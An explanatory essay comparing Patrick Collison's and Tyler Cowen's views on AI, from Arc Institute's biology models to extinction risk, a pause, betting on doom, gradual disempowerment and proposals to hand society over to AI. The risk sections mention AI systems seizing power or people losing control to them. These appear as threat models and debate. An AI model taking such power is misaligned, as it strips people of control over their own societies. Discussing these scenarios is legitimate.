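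Arc also has its own technology centres, which develop tools that a single laboratory would struggle to build. Scientists can make a career there without running a laboratory or applying for grants. Collison told Patel that one such scientist had led the work on bridge editing, a new way to change DNA. He thought the project might not have happened elsewhere, though he couldn't be sure because nobody had asked the NIH to fund it. He recalled that the NIH had rejected early applications for work on CRISPR and mRNA vaccines.

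Arc's main target is complex disease. A pathogen causes an infectious disease and a single mutation causes Huntington's, but a complex disease arises from many genes and the environment. Collison includes most cancers and most autoimmune and neurodegenerative diseases. In *Arc Discoveries*, he says humanity has never cured a complex disease. That claim depends on which cancers he counts as complex, since doctors often cure some, such as testicular cancer, but it is easier to defend for Alzheimer's.

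Patrick Collison thinks AI can help because, as he said on The a16z Show, biologists can now "read, think and write" at the level of the single cell. He calls this a new kind of "Turing loop".

Single-cell sequencing can show which genes each cell is using, whereas older methods averaged over many cells. Researchers can then use a model to find patterns in the data. The Arc Institute says its model Evo 2 was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA, and can process a million at a time. Evo 2 can also generate new DNA. Arc scientists used it to design complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, then made the phages and showed that they killed E. coli.

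The last step is to edit real cells. Researchers can alter each of the roughly 20,000 human genes in turn, expose the cells to a drug or some other stress, and see what difference each change makes. This helps them tell which genes cause an effect and which are only correlated with it. They then sequence the edited cells, give the results to the model and start again.

Collison hopes this will reveal how diseases such as Alzheimer's develop. Even if genes play only a small part, they could point to a biological pathway that an ordinary drug could block. He told Patel in 2024 that this was speculative and none of it had happened yet.

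By 2025, Arc had an AI system called Germinal that designs antibodies, the proteins that help the immune system recognise intruders, with a success rate of up to 22 per cent. Collison wrote that a laboratory might therefore have to test a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. At 22 per cent, testing 19 candidates gives a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with about 4,600 candidates for the same chance at a success rate of one in a thousand. But 22 per cent is the best rate, not the average, and a successful antibody must still go through clinical trials, which Germinal does not shorten, before it can become a drug.

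None of these results is yet a treatment for a complex disease. Bridge editing can change up to a million base pairs in human cells. Arc scientists used it to remove the repeated DNA that causes Friedreich's ataxia, which, like Huntington's, is a single-gene disease. Collison suggests that repeated edits could one day deal with traits that depend on many genes, but he calls himself biased about Arc's work.

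He doesn't expect AI to make institutions less important. On The a16z Show he said that people's decisions about how to use AI would matter a great deal, and rejected the view that it will "magically solve all the problems". He thought that someone in 2005 could have predicted the world of 2015 fairly well, but that in 2025 the range of possible worlds for 2035 was extremely broad.

### Does the number of minds matter?

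Cowen also emphasises institutions, and he doubts that more intelligence would achieve much by itself. In 2024 he told Patel that the quality of the best people and institutions matters more than numbers, and he referred to a conversation Patel had had with "Patrick" the night before. Patrick was probably Collison, although neither man used a surname.

Cowen argues that success requires more than intelligence. He says that differences in IQ have surprisingly little effect on wages. In his view, very successful people score eight or nine out of ten on eight or nine different traits, are off the scale on one of them, and are very determined. Such combinations are rare. Courage is also scarce, and he thinks founders are valuable partly because they can make big changes that other managers would be afraid to make. He points out that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although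 plenty of people know how to provide it.

Fast Grants offers some support for this. Many of the grants went to researchers at top-twenty institutions, and many first-rate scientists said they couldn't have done the work without them. They were capable of the work but lacked the money or permission to do it. The wage evidence is weaker, because wages don't measure the value of discoveries. A scientist whose idea makes millions of people better off usually receives very little of the benefit.

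Cowen's argument seems weakest where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Automatic checking makes it more useful to run many attempts. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 independent attempts have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one proof, and a computer can find it among the failures. Quality still matters, since a model with no chance of success would fail however many times it tried. But success in mathematics may not need the rare combination of traits that Cowen describes. A model could achieve a lot with one outstanding ability, because it wouldn't have to persuade a committee or run a laboratory.

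On 1 October, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. AI had made papers much easier to write, and monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. People still had to decide which papers to accept, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Despite the limit, submissions rose to 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported.

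Biology has no equivalent of Lean. Arc can test whether an antibody works in the laboratory, but doctors will have to give a treatment to patients and wait to find out whether it cures Alzheimer's.

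## AI risk and human control

Some people fear that AI might kill everyone. Another fear is that humans might survive but lose control of their societies because AI systems seize power, people hand it over, or human influence gradually declines. A third is that AI might work as intended and look after people so well that they stop doing much for themselves. Cowen and Collison have discussed these risks separately, with Cowen arguing mainly about extinction and Collison mainly about the loss of initiative.

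### Extinction and the case for a pause

Cowen set out his position in a March 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He thinks nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a technology this important, just as nobody foresaw those of fire or the printing press. He treats extinction as one distant possibility among many. He argues that because destruction is easier to imagine than creation, people become more pessimistic the longer they talk about an uncertain future.

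He also argued that stopping AI development has drawbacks. Since the Second World War, Americans had lived with little radical technological change and with their country dominant, and he thought this calm was ending whatever they did about AI. He argued that a pause would not restore it and would mean losing AI's benefits, including help against other dangers to civilisation.

Unpredictability is a weak reason for calm, because people who can't predict what a technology will do can't rule out disaster. Even a 5 per cent chance of extinction should matter a great deal to someone who, like Cowen, makes the survival of civilisation a condition of growth. Fire and printing also spread slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes. Collison made a similar point about earlier technology in November 2026, though not in reply to Cowen. He wrote that nobody in 1700 was trying to remake humanity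 within a couple of years, so there was room for "error correction".

Cowen has since drawn a less comfortable conclusion from uncertainty. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) said that life feels pretty good now and can always get worse, so "if you're agnostic, you ought to be worried". He was talking about AI upending a whole professional class, not about extinction, and he still expected strong AI to do more good than harm.

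His other argument against waiting, in the 2023 post, was that it made no sense to let China take the lead and face the problem of controlling AI in its own way. He thought governments could not reach an international agreement, since they could not even make existing world bodies work.

This is a good argument against America stopping alone. Its strength against a joint pause depends on how likely the agreement is to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 5 per cent without a pause, 3 per cent if both countries keep to one, and 6 per cent if China breaks it. The pause would then lower the risk on average if China were more than one-third likely to keep to it. An agreement could therefore be worth trying even if it would probably fail, unless the delay itself did too much harm.

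Collison has said much less about extinction. In the longer posts collected on his website, he calls AI's risks "surely very real" but gives no probability, and he neither supports nor opposes a pause. He came closest to taking a position in December 2025, in a review of *War and Peace*. He wrote that people who wanted to avoid a race, pause, or solve safety first had been "mostly swept away by the tide", and that those who nudged events without trying to control them had done better so far. He compared the second group to Kutuzov, Tolstoy's patient Russian general, but didn't say they were right. He was making the best modern case for Tolstoy's view that individuals don't steer history, a view he rejects in the same review.

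His posts also contain only hints of his views on regulation. In September 2024 he quoted at length from Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, including a passage that criticises the European Union's AI Act for placing extra requirements on large models. He added no opinion about the Act. But he does not object to all restraint. Writing about *Moby Dick* in 2025, he said that whaling showed why the more cautious culture of the 1960s had been necessary, since people had been "careering towards acts of annihilation".

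### Should people who fear AI bet on it?

Cowen has also challenged people who fear AI to name investments that follow from their beliefs, as the journalist Matthew Yglesias reported in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). The challenge is appealing because a bet, unlike talk, puts money at risk. If well-informed people believed disaster was coming, one might expect them to bet on it and their trades to move prices.

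That assumes that people who fear AI would bet against it. Yglesias replied that worriers had mostly given him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, or to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock. Some recommended options that pay off only if the whole stock market rises sharply. The worriers believe that AI will become enormously powerful and that this carries a real chance of extinction. For an investor, the first belief matters far more, and the opposing view is that AI is a bubble.

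The challenge also assumes that someone who bets on disaster can collect. Suppose an asset will double in value if humanity survives, and the risk of extinction is 5 per cent. A hundred dollars in the asset is worth $190 on average, because it has a 95 per cent chance of becoming $200 and is otherwise useless. A hundred dollars in cash is worth $95 on average. The asset is twice as good as cash, and would be even if the risk were 50 per cent, because extinction makes both worthless. Someone who shorts $100 of the asset loses $100 if humanity survives and gets nothing they can spend if it doesn't.

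A pessimist could make money if other investors panicked in time. If the price halved a year before the end, the bet against the asset would gain $50. The bet loses $100 if all goes well, so it would make money on average only if the chance of such a panic were above two-thirds.

Borrowing is a better way to bet on extinction, because the borrower can spend the money now and may never have to repay it. But a 5 per cent risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.26 per cent a year, which would justify paying only about a quarter of a percentage point more in interest. Someone who saw a 50 per cent risk within ten years should be willing to pay about 7 points more. Cowen's challenge is fairest when aimed at people who see a risk that high and still save for retirement as usual, although they could reply that they are saving for the boom.

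The risk is also hard to infer from interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or to be much richer, and either belief pushes rates up. Low rates would therefore count against both outcomes, but high rates would not show which one investors expected.

Yglesias concedes that it is "a little embarrassing" for people worried about AI that their view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism. Cowen's challenge works better for smaller disasters, because people who bet on them correctly would survive to collect their winnings. Someone who expects AI to cause a ruinous cyberattack, or governments to ban new models, should be able to name the shares that would fall.

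### Who would be in control

A rising stock market would not be evidence that people were keeping control, because AI companies could keep becoming more valuable as people lost it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this loss could happen without any AI seizing power. In their account, economies, states and cultures have served people's interests because they needed people to take part. Once AI can do the work better, firms and governments that insist on human involvement fall behind those that don't. Companies that gain from this can spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to protect their place in the economy through politics.

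In his DeepMind talk, Cowen thought it more likely that governments and AI would compete while depending on each other than that a government would swallow AI "like a pill" and become a super-government, though he thought that was possible. He compared this relationship to the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Governments would threaten the AI companies but would need them too much to simply give them orders. The result would not be "narrowly democratic in the traditional sense", and local mayors might lose power to national leaders with better systems. He expected people to keep arguing about who has legitimate authority. He said AIs would do that better, but "I don't think we're just going to let them do it".

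This hope is hard to reconcile with what Cowen said earlier in the talk. He predicted that about two-thirds of London's "people who follow the rules", the well-schooled lawyers, bankers and consultants, would lose their position within 20 or 25 years to people obsessed with AI. Political movements might try to stop this, but he doubted they could, because AI work can move abroad and a more productive technology is hard to keep out of the market. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the same competitive pressure will push humans out of government. Cowen's best answer may be the reasoning behind his growth forecast, that public bodies face little competition and can stay slow and human-run for a long time, though rivalry between countries would weaken that protection.

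In an essay on X on 25 November 2026, Collison drew on Alexis de Tocqueville, the French author of *Democracy in America*, to warn about living alongside far more numerous and capable AIs. He called the European settlers' technology "a kind of superintelligence" relative to that of Native Americans. Tocqueville thought that contact with the settlers had itself damaged Native American societies, in addition to violence and dispossession. Collison added that some Pacific islands suffered similarly with less dispossession. However, epidemics killed many people in both places, so it is hard to know how much of the harm came from meeting a more advanced culture.

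If people do keep control of AI, they will need some way to restrain themselves. Tocqueville believed that religion restrained Americans, whose laws let them do almost anything. Collison asks which ideas or religions might help people use AI well. Cowen wasn't answering Collison when he spoke at DeepMind, but he guessed there that perhaps 2 per cent of people would use AI to write their own sacred books, and that priests, rabbis and imams would lose some authority as believers took their questions to a chatbot. A faith that people can rewrite to suit themselves is less likely to restrain them.

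On 8 November, Collison pointed out that if AIs have any moral worth, their numbers could make them matter more than humanity to a utilitarian, who adds up everyone's well-being. With a quadrillion AIs and 8 billion people, each AI would need only 1/125,000 of a person's moral weight for the two groups to count equally. He wrote that anyone who dislikes this conclusion must deny that AIs can have moral worth, reject utilitarianism, or deny that AIs could ever far outnumber people. The number of AIs is partly a choice, because people could avoid the problem by building fewer if they still controlled how many were built.

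That same month, people in and around the AI companies were arguing about handover, which means choosing to put AI in charge of society. In *Handing over humanity*, the science writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes and disputes a case for it by Scott Alexander, an influential blogger. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims were good for them, Alexander would let it "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo doubts that anyone could ever be sure an AI was fully aligned, and asks what democracy would mean after a handover and when most of humanity would have consented. She put support for handover at 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community, according to Williams (2026) in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied being a supporter. Mowshowitz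 (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that handover is a bad solution but have no better one. The only better option he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

Collison did not take a side in this debate, at least in his collected posts. Three days before Teslo published, he had asked whether humans would be in control in the optimistic scenario, "whatever that means". His Tocqueville essay never uses the word "handover", but it cites an older piece by Alexander, *Meditations on Moloch*, as an example of the hope that AI will settle the conflicts that humans can't. Collison's reply bears on handover because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned AI. He asks what happens to people when they no longer make the decisions, while Alexander's condition is meant to ensure that the AI makes them well.

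### Life under AI that works

Tocqueville's chief fear for democracy was what writers now call soft despotism. He imagined a mild power that keeps people comfortable and amused, makes their choices for them and leaves them in "perpetual childhood". Collison sees a strong resemblance to Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which AIs run a society of great abundance. AI's supporters often mention the novels as a future to hope for, but Banks said the humans in them were "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

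Tocqueville admired Americans' self-reliance, and he thought people acquired it by governing themselves. In Collison's example, townspeople who decide whether to pay for a school also get practice in governing. An AI might make a better decision, but the townspeople wouldn't get that practice.

The example is persuasive for schools, where a mistake is usually bearable. It is less persuasive for a hospital's choice of treatment, where the practice could kill people. People could use AI's judgement in such cases and make other decisions themselves, although they would have to accept somewhat worse results from the decisions they made. Many people also don't get the practice now, because they never go to a town meeting.

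Collison's other, harsher example is Tocqueville's comparison of Ohio, which had no slavery, with Kentucky, which did. Tocqueville found that slavery had made work dishonourable among white Kentuckians, and that slaveowners freed from labour had become idle and proud instead of turning to study or art. Collison asks whether AI might do something similar to people who no longer need to work. But Tocqueville also noted that energetic Kentuckians moved to Ohio, so some of the contrast came from where people chose to live. Slaveowners also despised work partly because they despised the people they forced to do it, so work that people share with machines may not carry the same shame.

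Collison had raised a related doubt ten days earlier. Adam Smith and Montesquieu thought commerce improved people by rewarding them for making things others valued. Mozart and Dickens wrote for money, and even rich amateurs such as Byron had a public shaped by commerce. One person might live well on free time and good books, Collison wrote, but he wanted to know what a whole society would be like if nobody had to produce anything. He asked AI's supporters what people would do in such a society and whether anyone would still achieve something great.

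Cowen had given DeepMind almost the opposite forecast in July. He expected people to be "drenched in meaning", to the point of exhaustion, because they would have to rebuild nearly every institution. He was sure this would take more than a year or two and warned that it could easily go wrong. He pointed to Buffalo, New York, where he finds the buildings from before 1940 gorgeous and the later ones ugly. He also said he would "run away screaming" if Americans had to rewrite their constitution today.

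Cowen's economic argument is that AI makes it more rewarding to work hard now, because those who learn to use it early will get ahead of those who wait. He says more leisure will come, but much later in life. John Maynard Keynes predicted in the 1930s that people would work 15 hours a week. Cowen said that people instead still work long hours when young and have gained a long retirement. At 64, he doesn't expect to see the extra leisure himself unless AI greatly extends his life.

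He listed jobs that would keep people busy. Many people would gather data for AIs, a sector he thought might become the largest after health care. Others would run medical experiments or take part in them, and Americans would move abroad to help countries such as Peru adopt AI on their own terms. These jobs address the fear of idleness better than they address Tocqueville's concern, because a person who works hard for fear of falling behind, or who earns a living as a test subject, may be busy and still decide very little.

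Collison and Cowen also disagree about how far people's preference for human work will protect human achievement. Cowen expects AI to beat people at logic and analytic philosophy, and he thinks there will be fewer professional intellectuals like himself. But he believes people will still care that a human wrote Hegel's books or sings Taylor Swift's songs, so thinkers and artists will put more of themselves into their work. Collison grants that this preference might save ceramics but doubts that it would save scholarship. He also notes that factories reportedly make much of what independent craft websites sell.

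Much of their disagreement is about timing. Cowen describes a transition he expects to outlast his career, and he allows that people may have little to do but play the flute and pet sheep "in some very distant future". Collison is asking about the society that comes after the transition. If it is as slow as Cowen expects, people will have longer to answer Collison's question, but Cowen's prediction that they'll be busy in the meantime doesn't answer it.

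### Their views on risk compared

Both men take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously, expect great benefits from it and think it will unsettle institutions that people now take for granted. Both have noted how hard it is to hold AI back. Cowen gives this as one reason not to try, while Collison has only observed that attempts so far have mostly failed.

Cowen thinks strong AI will probably be good on balance. In his posts, Collison is enthusiastic about particular uses, especially in medicine, but he finds it strange that the good outcome as a whole remains so "opaque". He asks what people will become in a world where AI has succeeded, a question Cowen mostly leaves to the distant future.

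Collison and Cowen can't be compared on every point. Collison's collected posts contain no estimate of extinction risk and no view on whether a pause would help China. Cowen did not discuss the moral worth of AIs in his DeepMind talk, so it can't be compared with Collison's argument about their numbers.
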